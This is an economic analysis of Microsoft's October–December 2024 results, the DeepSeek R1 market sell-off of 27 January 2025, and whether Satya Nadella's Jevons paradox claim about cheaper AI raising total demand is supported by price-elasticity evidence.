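# Microsoft's January 2025 earnings, the DeepSeek shock and Nadella's Jevons paradox argument

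## Why did a Chinese AI model put Microsoft's spending in question?

On 27 January 2025, investors sold off shares in American chipmakers and power companies because of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The model came close to the best American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion that year on data centres for AI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that cheaper AI would raise total demand, an idea economists call the Jevons paradox. Microsoft reported its results for October to December 2024 on 29 January, but they did not calm investors, and its shares fell 6.2% the next day.

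### How a cloud company earns money from AI

Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage and AI models, so a bank or a hospital can run its software on Microsoft's machines instead of buying its own. The machines are housed in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. McKenna reported in *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks* (2025) that Azure had almost a quarter of the cloud market.

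AI needs these machines for training and for inference. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of them come from the American company Nvidia. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with every question users ask. Customers typically pay for inference by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

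Azure can earn money from both training and running AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses Azure's chips to train its models. A business that wants AI in its own product can call a model through Azure and pay for what it uses. Microsoft also sells AI inside its own software under the name Copilot.

Microsoft has to pay for data centres long before they bring in revenue. Spending on lasting assets such as these and the chips inside them is called capital expenditure, or capex. Before Microsoft can rent out computing at a new site, it has to find land, secure electricity, put up a building and fill it with servers, which can take years. Customers then pay as they use the machines. The company therefore has to guess demand well in advance. If it guesses too low, it cannot serve all its customers. AI work had already left Microsoft short of capacity in 2024, according to CIO Dive (2025),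 and the company had nearly doubled its capex, to $20 billion in the quarter from July to September. Guessing too high would leave it with expensive chips that lose value while they stand idle.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a routing step picks a few of the model's many sub-networks to process each token. This reduces the computing needed to train and use the model.

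The famous figure of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek's V3 model comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's reduced-capability H800 chips. The main run, over 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

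That figure is a hypothetical cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it counts only rent, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. V3 may also have benefited from other companies' spending. DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged that their training text included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3 could have learned indirectly.

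Within those limits, the number is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it against standard formulas that estimate the computing a model needs from its size and the amount of training text. The formulas give about 2.5 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. McKenna wrote that the claim of under $6 million appeared "to be misleading or untrue". "Misleading" is fair, given how people used the figure. For example, Rogelberg (2025) called it a "budget" in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* and compared it with the $100 million that OpenAI had put into training GPT-4. But the check gives no reason to think the figure is untrue for the training run it describes.

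R1, the model that moved the markets, followed in the week of 20 January. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the leading model of this kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1. The team gave the base version of V3 problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. In a first version trained by this method alone, the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the written working grew steadily longer. R1 itself went through further rounds of training to make its output readable and more generally useful.

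The two models were close in ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam against o1's 79.2%, and both did better than about 96% of human entrants in programming contests. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and was far behind on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they could not easily use the model from mainland China. Some outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 tied for first there with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after a correction for writing style.

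DeepSeek also gave R1 away, under a licence that lets anyone download, run and alter it. In the revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues estimate that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. That sum excludes the preparatory experiments, which they ran on a smaller model with different chips.

### From a cheap model to oversized data centres

Until then, the case for building had rested on the belief that better AI needs ever more chips. The property news site Bisnow described a new fear that the same goals might be met with far fewer chips, and perhaps far fewer data centres and far less power.

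1. R1 is about as capable as OpenAI's best reasoning model.
2. DeepSeek used far less computing to make it than American companies use for theirs.
3. Other developers can copy the method, so a given amount of AI work will need fewer chips.
4. The world will therefore need fewer chips in total, and the data centres that Microsoft and others have planned are too large. **This step assumes that demand for AI stays fixed when its price falls.**

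The benchmark scores mostly support the first step, but the second is weaker than it looked in January 2025. VOA's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025), a Reuters report, compared Microsoft's $80 billion with DeepSeek's roughly $6 million, a ratio of more than 13,000 to one. It added that, according to technology executives and Wall Street analysts, the $6 million covered computing power and not all the costs of development. The figures are even less comparable than that suggests, because DeepSeek's is rent for a single training run, while Microsoft's pays for buildings and machines that will train many models and then serve customers for years.

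As for the third step, V3's design saves computing at inference as well as in training. But R1 can spend thousands of tokens on one hard question, so a model that is cheap to train can still need a lot of computing per answer.

The fourth step is to calculate total computing, which equals the amount of AI work people want times the computing each piece of work takes. If the computing per piece falls to a tenth and people want the same amount of work, total computing also falls to a tenth, and much of the planned building is waste. If they want ten times as much work, total computing stays the same, and if they want twenty times as much, it doubles. DeepSeek's papers contain nothing about which of these will happen. Nadella addressed that question in his Jevons post on the day of the sell-off.

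Some analysts rejected the conclusion that same Monday. The investment bank Cantor called "fears of peak spending on GPUs" the furthest thing from the truth and expected the industry to want more computing. Brian Colello, a strategist at the investment research firm Morningstar, made the narrower point that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, as Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout*. When customers are already waiting for chips, a modest efficiency gain would shorten the wait without leaving chips idle, even if demand stayed fixed. A tenfold gain could leave some idle.

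### The sell-off of 27 January

Over the weekend DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history and more than double the previous record, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025), a CNBC report.

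Share prices fell across the whole data-centre supply chain. Choe, of the Associated Press, noted that the biggest loser in the S&P 500 was the power producer Vistra. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, found falls of around 20% at power producers as far away as Canada. One reason is that much of the power industry's expected growth depended on AI. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, quoted by Utility Dive, estimated that AI made up about 75% of most forecasts of US electricity demand into the 2030s (presumably they meant the growth in demand). Companies that fit out data centres did no better, according to the full-day figures in Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%, Outpace Semiconductor Rout* (2025).

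| Company | Business | Share price, 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Cooling and power equipment for data centres | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity generation | −28.3% |
| Comfort Systems | Building services contractor | −25.7% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity generation, mainly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | −14% |
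| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Meta | Facebook's parent company | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

Investors panicked selectively, mostly selling shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure rather than those that buy it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq closed down 3.07% and the S&P 500 closed down 1.46%, according to CNBC figures carried by NBC Connecticut (2025), but 351 S&P 500 companies rose that day. Meta gained, although it too was spending heavily on data centres. Business software companies such as Salesforce also rose, as investors expected cheaper models to cut their costs.

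Microsoft fits neither group neatly. It spends billions on chips, so cheaper AI saves it money. But it also sells computing, and customers who need less may pay it less. The stock's fall of about 2% suggests that investors thought these effects roughly cancelled out, or that they were waiting for Wednesday's results.

### What Microsoft had at stake

Less than four weeks earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), a blog post of 3 January, that the company was on track to invest about $80 billion in FY2025 (July 2024 to June 2025). The money was for data centres to train AI models and to run AI and cloud applications, and more than half of it would go to sites in the United States. Because the plan covered running models as well as training them, a cheaper way to train them weakened only part of the case for it.

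Microsoft was also exposed through OpenAI. It had invested nearly $14 billion in the company and recorded a share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts (NBC New York, 2025). It built Copilot on OpenAI's technology. Bank of America analysts cited by McKenna estimated that a third of Azure's growth came from running ChatGPT. If a free model could do most of what o1 did, OpenAI might have to cut its prices, which would hurt Microsoft both as an investor and as a partner with a share of the revenue.

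The same analysts still thought DeepSeek was good news for Microsoft, because lower computing costs would widen its margins on products such as Copilot. They saw more risk for Oracle, which rents out Nvidia's chips to companies that might now need fewer of them. But Azure rents them out too, so Microsoft faced some of the same risk.

Microsoft's ties to OpenAI had also just loosened. On 21 January, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX were the first to put in equity. Microsoft appeared only as a technology partner and was absent from the White House press conference for the project.

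Microsoft (2025) published the matching changes to its OpenAI contract at the same time. Its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity became a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined the business. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. Until 2030, Microsoft would keep its rights to use OpenAI's technology, the two companies would continue to share revenue in both directions, and developers would still have to use Azure to build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services, but Microsoft gave no figure.

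This was useful to Microsoft, which faced doubts about overbuilding, because the company could now let Oracle and SoftBank carry the cost and risk of the giant sites where OpenAI would train its next models. But OpenAI, which accounted for a third of Azure's growth, could also take some of its future business to a competitor just as Microsoft was filling new data centres of its own.

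## What did Microsoft report, and why did its shares fall?

Microsoft earned more revenue and profit in the quarter than analysts had expected, but Azure grew slightly less than many of them had hoped. The company also forecast less revenue for the next quarter than they had expected. Its shares fell 6.2% on 30 January, their worst day since October 2022, according to NBC New York's *Microsoft stock slumps more than 6% on disappointing revenue outlook* (2025). The forecast, especially for Azure, was the most likely trigger. Heavy spending on data centres made investors less forgiving, and DeepSeek probably mattered less.

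### The quarter against expectations

Investors compare results with the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts, because a share price already reflects the growth investors expect. Consensus figures differ because several firms compile them, each from its own set of analysts. Most of the consensus figures below come from NBC New York, and those from Visible Alpha come from The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft shares slide as cloud forecast, AI spending disappoint*.

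| Measure | Microsoft | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $69.63 billion | $68.78 billion (LSEG) |
| Earnings per share | $3.23 | $3.11 (LSEG) |
| Productivity and Business Processes (Office, LinkedIn) | $29.44 billion | $28.89 billion (StreetAccount) |
| Intelligent Cloud (Azure, server software) | $25.54 billion | $25.83 billion (StreetAccount) |
| More Personal Computing (Windows, Xbox) | $14.65 billion | $14.29 billion (StreetAccount) |
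| Azure growth | 31% | 31.1% (StreetAccount), 31.8% (Visible Alpha), 31.9% (CNBC) |
| Forecast revenue, January to March | $67.7–68.7 billion | $69.78 billion (LSEG) |
| Forecast Azure growth, January to March | 31–32% | 33% (Visible Alpha), 33.4% (StreetAccount) |

Microsoft (2025) reported that revenue rose 12% from a year earlier and net income rose 10%, to $24.1 billion. The company beat the profit forecast despite an unplanned write-down of its stake in Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors was abandoning. New contracts with business customers rose 67%, mostly because of OpenAI's new commitment to buy Azure services.

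Intelligent Cloud was the exception, with revenue about 1% below StreetAccount's consensus and $6 million below the bottom of the range Microsoft had forecast in October. The dollar had strengthened since then, which reduced the value of foreign sales. In constant currency, which removes exchange-rate changes, the segment grew 19%, inside the forecast range of 18% to 20%. Azure was part of the problem, but CRN's *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings* (2025) noted that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also pointed to weak sales of support services and of server software that customers run on their own machines.

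Azure grew 31%, down from 33% in the previous quarter. This was below the CNBC and Visible Alpha figures but level with StreetAccount's 31.1%, because Microsoft rounds its growth rates to whole numbers. It was also at the bottom of the range that Microsoft (2024) had forecast on its October earnings call, which was 31% to 32% in constant currency. Investors may have hoped for more because Azure had grown 34% in constant currency the quarter before, beating Microsoft's forecast of 33%.

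### Which part of Azure slowed down

Microsoft did not publish Azure's revenue in dollars at the time, but its growth figures are enough to calculate AI's share of that revenue. Azure grew 31%, and AI services contributed 13 percentage points of that growth. If Azure's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier is set at 100, AI revenue rose by 13. Microsoft reported that this was a 157% increase, so AI revenue a year earlier was 13 ÷ 1.57, or about 8.3% of Azure's total.

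| | A year earlier | October–December 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 8.3 | 21.3 | 157% |
| Everything else | 91.7 | 109.7 | about 20% |
| Azure in total | 100 | 131 | 31% |

AI's share of Azure's revenue therefore doubled in a year, from about 8% to about 16%. The other services still brought in about 84% of the revenue and grew by 20%, give or take a percentage point for rounding.

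The slowdown came entirely from these other services. Their contribution to growth in constant currency fell from roughly 22 points in the previous quarter to 18, while AI's rose from roughly 12 to 13. About one of the four lost points was an accounting effect, because the mix of contracts had let Microsoft recognise some extra revenue in the earlier quarter. In October, Hood had expected AI to contribute about as much as before, which left 19 or 20 points for the other services. They fell slightly short of that, although AI did slightly better than she had expected.

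On the January call, Hood said that power and data-centre space were still short, but that Microsoft had brought some new AI capacity into service weeks early and could sell it immediately (Microsoft, 2025).

The trouble outside AI was in what Microsoft calls its "scale motions", sales made mostly through partner companies. In summer 2024, at the start of its fiscal year, Microsoft changed how it divided marketing money, staff and incentives between new AI projects and older work such as moving customers' existing software to Azure. The new balance turned out to be wrong. Hood said Microsoft was already adjusting it, but she expected some effect on sales until the end of June.

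In *Microsoft Earnings*, an analysis for Morningstar, Romanoff (2025) described the problem as partners chasing the surge of interest in AI and neglecting traditional work for small and medium-sized clients. Raimo Lenschow of Barclays was harsher, telling Reuters that Microsoft had "overly focused on AI workloads at the expense of core Azure". Nadella partly accepted the trade-off, saying on the call, "You would rather win the new than just protect the past." He also said the large migrations were in good shape.

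If this account is right, the push for AI drew sales effort away from five-sixths of the business, a cost that capex leaves out, and the Azure figure is not evidence of weak demand for AI. But the account comes from management, and Microsoft published no figures for partner sales. Outsiders could not rule out that customers who bought through partners were cutting back or that competitors were taking some of them.

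### The $13 billion AI business

Microsoft's most quoted number that day was an annual AI revenue run rate of more than $13 billion, up 175% from a year earlier. In October the company had expected the rate to pass $10 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Microsoft's AI revenue over the past year was less than $13 billion, because at that growth rate the earlier months brought in much less. The run rate works out to about $3.25 billion a quarter, or just under 5% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft did not say whether it had multiplied a quarter's revenue by four or a single month's by twelve. If it used December alone, AI revenue for the quarter was probably below $3.25 billion.

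Microsoft gave no detailed breakdown of its AI business on its earnings calls, according to the investment firm BOND, which listed the likely contents as Azure's AI services, the Copilot products and "others". Hood confirmed that both Azure and Copilot had done better than expected, and said that Copilot had gained users and sold at a good price per user. In October, Nadella had described the AI business as "all inference" and said that Microsoft was turning away customers who only wanted to rent chips for training.

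Azure's revenue for the fiscal year to June 2025 allows a rough check of the split. It was more than $75 billion, Cheddar reported when Microsoft first disclosed the figure. That is about $19 billion in an average quarter, and 16% of that is about $3 billion. On this estimate, most of the AI business was in Azure, and Copilot sales were still small.

Microsoft also did not say how much of the $13 billion came from OpenAI. It first disclosed OpenAI's contribution in 2026. Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%* (2026) quotes the figure as $24.1 billion for the fiscal year to June 2026, "inclusive of revenue sharing payments". According to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*, Bloomberg estimated Microsoft's total AI revenue for that year at about $34 billion, which would make OpenAI's share roughly 70%. Bloomberg's total is projected from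 an earlier growth rate, and OpenAI's share may have been different in late 2024. If it was close to that high, the $13 billion is weaker evidence of broad demand than it looked, because much of it came from one company that Microsoft had helped to fund. OpenAI used some of the computing it bought to serve real users, but it paid for the computing partly with investors' money.

### The forecast

The midpoint of Hood's revenue forecast for January to March was almost $1.6 billion, or 2.3%, below LSEG's consensus. Part of the gap came from the dollar, which had strengthened since October. Hood said this would cut revenue by about $1 billion compared with what she had assumed then. Romanoff calculated that without this effect the forecast would have been less than 1% below consensus. His calculation assumes that analysts had not yet allowed for the stronger dollar. If some had, the underlying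 shortfall was larger.

Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 31% to 32%, one to two points below what analysts expected. The forecast was in constant currency, so exchange rates cannot explain the shortfall. It was also hard to reconcile with Hood's October forecast that Azure would grow faster from January to June than from July to December as new AI capacity opened. On the January call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked her whether she was still comfortable with the October forecast. Hood did not repeat it, but said she was as confident as before about AI and was waiting to see how partner sales developed.

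Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan wrote that Microsoft "did not recommit" to the speed-up as it had three months earlier, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud outlook knocks shares, Meta rises on AI payoff signs* (2025). Lenschow concluded that the speed-up was "not playing out". Investors had only the forecast on 30 January, but Lenschow turned out to be too pessimistic. Azure grew 34% over the full fiscal year, so it must have grown faster than that in the second half.

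### Why investors sold

The order of events on the evening of 29 January suggests that the forecast caused the fall. Reuters' *Microsoft results disappoint investors wanting more from AI* (2025), an early report that already included the Azure result, put the shares down 2%. They were down more than 5% after Hood gave the forecast on the call. Kiplinger's *Why Microsoft Stock Is Sinking After Earnings* (2025) also said the mood changed with the forecast, and Romanoff thought the forecast explained the fall. The timing is not conclusive, because executives discussed capex, partner sales and DeepSeek on the same call.

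Microsoft's shares cost about 32 times the company's expected annual earnings, so most of their value depended on profits many years away. If Azure's slower growth lasted, it would reduce all of those profits, so a revenue shortfall of only 1% or 2% could take 6% off the share price.

Some investors were unhappy about spending. Capital expenditure (capex), including finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), was $22.6 billion, above the Visible Alpha consensus of $20.95 billion. Cash capex, which excludes those leases, was $15.8 billion, almost exactly as expected. One market commentator, quoted in Kitco's *S&P 500 flat as declines in Microsoft, Nvidia offset other tech gains* (2025), said investors had been waiting to hear of a decline in capex and "didn't really get that".

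In the Fortune article *Here's why Microsoft's stock got pummeled*, Kahn (2025) made the related argument that the build-out was reducing profits. Microsoft's cloud gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell two percentage points to 70%. (An analyst quoted in the article mistakenly called this "a 70% decline".) Free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell 29% to $6.5 billion. But Microsoft's overall operating margin, which also takes in costs such as salaries and marketing, rose two percentage points to 45%.

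The rise in Meta's shares is the best evidence that capital spending alone didn't cause Microsoft's fall. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, mostly on AI, and reported results on the same evening as Microsoft. Its shares rose the next day, by about 4% at one point and by 1.6% in the early afternoon, according to the Associated Press's *Stock market today* (2025). Its forecast for the next quarter was muted too, but its revenue had grown 21%, more than analysts expected. Investors seem to have accepted heavy spending when growth was strong enough. They reacted similarly a year later, when Microsoft fell 10% after another disappointing cloud result and Meta gained 10%, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plunges, Meta rallies as investors demand AI payoffs* (2026).

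The comparison is flawed because Microsoft sells AI as well as using it, so it has more to lose than Meta if AI prices collapse. Meta uses AI to improve its own advertising, so cheaper models simply lower its costs.

That exposure is the main reason to think DeepSeek played a part. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft's cloud competitors could offer R1 too. If business customers were content with it, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models would matter less, and a price war could follow. But investors already knew about R1 on 27 January, when Microsoft's shares fell only about 2%. Just before the results, the shares were still up 5% for the year, against about 3% for the S&P 500. R1 cannot have affected sales in the quarter, which ended three weeks before its release, and Hood attributed the weakness in the Azure forecast to the non-AI part of the business. DeepSeek may still have made investors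 less patient with Microsoft's heavy spending.

Analysts mostly treated the bad news as temporary. About four brokerages lowered their price targets for Microsoft, according to Reuters. Goldman Sachs's Kash Rangan still counted it among the "most compelling investment opportunities" in the industry, and Romanoff kept his estimate of the shares' value at $490. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein praised the AI business but wanted management to pay more attention to the rest of Azure. These reactions fit a sales problem lasting a few quarters better than a collapse in the value of AI computing. They are weak evidence, though, because analysts rarely withdraw a recommendation overnight.

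A one-day price move cannot show how much each cause contributed. Investors learned of the Azure result, the forecast and the capex on the same evening, along with good news about AI sales and new contracts, and the 6.2% fall was the net effect. Nobody can observe how the shares would have moved with the same forecast and half the capex, or without DeepSeek's release. The causes may also have strengthened one another, because slower growth makes the same spending look riskier. Since prices respond to the gap between news and expectations, shares can fall even when demand is growing rapidly. Nor does the fall show whether the data centres would eventually pay for themselves.

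## Does cheaper AI raise total demand, as Nadella argued?

People use more AI when it gets cheaper, but Nadella's argument requires usage to grow faster than the price falls. Otherwise, customers do not spend more in total or need more chips. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 suggest that price cuts alone do not increase usage that much in the short run. Spending on AI has grown anyway, probably in large part because models improved and companies found new uses for them.

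### Nadella's case

Nadella posted his argument on X late on Sunday 26 January, US Pacific time, a few hours before American markets opened. "Jevons paradox strikes again," he wrote, and predicted that more efficient and accessible AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of".

On the earnings call three days later, Nadella said that each new generation of hardware had typically given Microsoft more than twice as much inference for the same money, according to the company's transcript. Each new generation of models had given more than ten times as much, thanks to better software. Together, these gains let a company do 20 times as much work for the same money. On this view, DeepSeek's low costs continued a trend that Microsoft had been watching for years. Nadella also concluded that Microsoft should not buy too much hardware at once, because next year's would be better, so his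 argument favours buying steadily.

Nadella said that when token prices fall, people can consume more and developers write more applications, whereas a model that is too expensive to run "won't generate any demand". He compared this with the move from companies' own servers to the cloud: "More people bought servers, except it was called cloud."

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the cloud did more than make computing cheaper. It also let a start-up rent one server for an hour, which few could do before. Some of the growth came from that convenience and would have happened without a price cut. Microsoft's own example of cheaper AI is Think Deeper, a feature that runs on OpenAI's o1, which the company made free for all Copilot users on the day of the call. That surely raised usage, but a free feature brings in no revenue directly.

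### Jevons's coal and the condition for the paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when people worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up the supply faster, though some hoped they would make it last longer. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, making iron becomes more profitable, so investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the better design saves.

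His best example was Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, while the iron industry's total use of coal rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron production must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. But Britain was also building its railways in those decades, and they would have needed a lot of iron even at the old price, so it is impossible to tell from Jevons's figures how much of the growth came from using coal more efficiently.

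The paradox is a possible outcome and not a law. A driver whose new car uses half as much fuel rarely drives twice as far. What matters is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. A simple demand curve shows why:

Q = A · p^(−ε)

Here Q is the number of tokens customers buy, p is the price per token, ε is the elasticity, and A is everything else that affects demand, such as model quality. Total spending is price times quantity, or A · p^(1−ε). If the price falls in proportion to the computing each token needs, total computing changes by the same factor as spending. Both rise after a price cut only if ε is greater than 1. The table shows the effect of cutting the price to a tenth with A constant.

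| Elasticity (ε) | Tokens used | Total spending and total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Token use rises in every row, so a rising token count is not evidence that the world needs more chips or that cloud companies will earn more. In the first row, customers use more than three times as many tokens, but the computing needed falls by two-thirds. Tokens also differ in the computing they require and the price customers pay. A small model needs far less computing per token than a large one, and providers charge much less for repeated text they have already processed and stored.

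### Estimates of the price response

Most public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. It publishes unusually detailed data, but it accounts for just under 1% of the market for inference, by Nagle and Yue's estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, so they may respond to prices differently from the large companies that use Azure.

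Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made the most careful estimate of how price affects demand. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and other parts of the study use Azure data, but the price estimates use only OpenRouter data on open-source models, which anyone may download and host. Several companies often host the same model at different prices. The researchers compared each host's daily token sales with its price, allowing for differences in speed and in the length of text it could handle. Because the hosts run the same model, model quality cannot explain the differences in price.

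Ignoring differences between models gives an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between hosts raises it to 1.11. With a standard error of 0.22, the plausible range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below 1. Some of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since the software can choose the host and takes price into account.

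If the whole market had an elasticity of 1.11, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by only about 29%. The market-wide elasticity is almost certainly lower, because a host that cuts its price also takes customers from other hosts.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two hosts each sell 100 tokens. The first cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more, 8 of them taken from the second host and 3 from new use. Its elasticity is about 1.1. If the second host then makes the same cut, it wins back its 8 tokens and adds 3 from new use, so both sell 103. The market has grown by 3% after a 10% price cut, an elasticity of about 0.3. Nobody has measured how much of the real response is switching. But Demirer and colleagues' estimate was so close to 1, even before any correction for switching, that they concluded the evidence goes against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

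They called the estimates preliminary. Three of them, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract covers supply, prices, turnover and differences between models, but not the elasticity.

A New York University student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), found a similar range using a different method. Because the posted prices of individual models hardly changed, Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed them for 27 weeks. His main estimate of 0.78 depends on a guess that the total market, including AI use outside OpenRouter, is twice the size of the observed one. When he assumed it was 1.5 times the size, the estimate rose to 1.10. The main estimate also includes switching between products, so it too overstates the response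 of the whole market.

The lowest figure, an elasticity of about 0.06, comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study plotted each model's usage against its average price and found that a price 10% lower went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

That figure is a poor guide to what a price cut would do, because it compares different models, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American developer Anthropic, cost almost $2 per million tokens, while Qwen 2 7B, a small model from China's Alibaba, cost 5 cents. Customers used the Claude model about 9,000 times as much, but not because it cost more. Differences in quality hide the effect of price, as they did in Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.55, made before they compared like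 with like. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that they had not tried to analyse causes. They also saw "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox in the heavy use of cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they based this on the number of tokens used, which rises when prices fall at any elasticity above zero.

### The long run, agents and better models

Nadella was defending data centres that would operate for many years, but these studies measure responses over days or weeks. A developer can switch hosts in an afternoon, but a company needs longer to decide what to do with cheap AI. Factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around electric motors, according to a journal article quoted by the blogger asator in *KI ist anders*. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis has to redesign its procedures, retrain staff and get regulatory approval. Demirer and colleagues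 accept that demand may respond more strongly over longer periods, which their short-run estimate cannot rule out.

Agents could make demand respond more strongly to lower prices in the long run. An agent is a system in which a model works through many steps, often using tools such as a web browser, and rereads its earlier work as it goes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, built a theoretical model in which companies choose how elaborate to make their agents. More steps give better results but use more tokens. When tokens become cheaper, companies sell more of their service and build agents that use more tokens per unit sold.

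The elasticity in their model is the sum of these two effects. For example, a 1% price cut might raise the amount of service sold by 0.5%, and making agents 1% more elaborate might raise the tokens needed per unit by 0.8%. Companies would then have to respond to the price cut by making their agents at least 0.625% more elaborate for the elasticity to reach 1 (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625). Zhang and Zhang prove that the Jevons paradox follows if companies respond strongly enough, but they do not measure whether companies do, which is the point in dispute.

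Zhang and Zhang describe the move to agents as a shift in demand, but in their equations it is a response to price. In the formula above, the response to price depends on ε. A demand shift is a rise in A, where customers want more tokens even at the old price, for example because a model can suddenly write reliable software.

Confusing the effect of lower prices with the effect of better models can lead an analyst to see a Jevons paradox where there is none. Suppose the price falls to a tenth, the elasticity is 0.5 and better models raise A fourfold. Usage then rises to 12.6 times its original level, and spending rises by 26%. An analyst who credited all the growth to the price cut would calculate an elasticity of 1.1 and conclude that Nadella was right. But the price cut alone would have reduced spending by about two-thirds, and spending rose only because the models improved.

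OpenRouter's growth looks more like a shift to better models than a response to lower prices per token. Weekly use in Lisk's data tripled in six months, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens, while the posted prices of individual models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid also held fairly steady during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Yet the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers mostly used the savings to move to better models. Since they bought more tokens at a steady price, their total spending must have grown, although some of that growth came from developers who had moved to OpenRouter from other sellers.

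This partly supports Nadella's argument. The price per token hardly fell, so by that measure the extra demand was a shift in demand rather than a response to price. But the price of a given level of capability collapsed and customers spent more, which is close to what he predicted. Efficiency can also cause the shift, because a developer with cheaper computing can afford to train a better model or let it reason for longer. Studies that compare hosts of the same model on the same day cannot detect this effect.

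Evidence from model launches is mixed. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, almost all the growth in its use came from the previous version, according to Demirer and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add new use without taking much from other models. That fits Nadella's argument, but other things were changing in the same weeks, and most launches had barely any visible effect on total use on OpenRouter.

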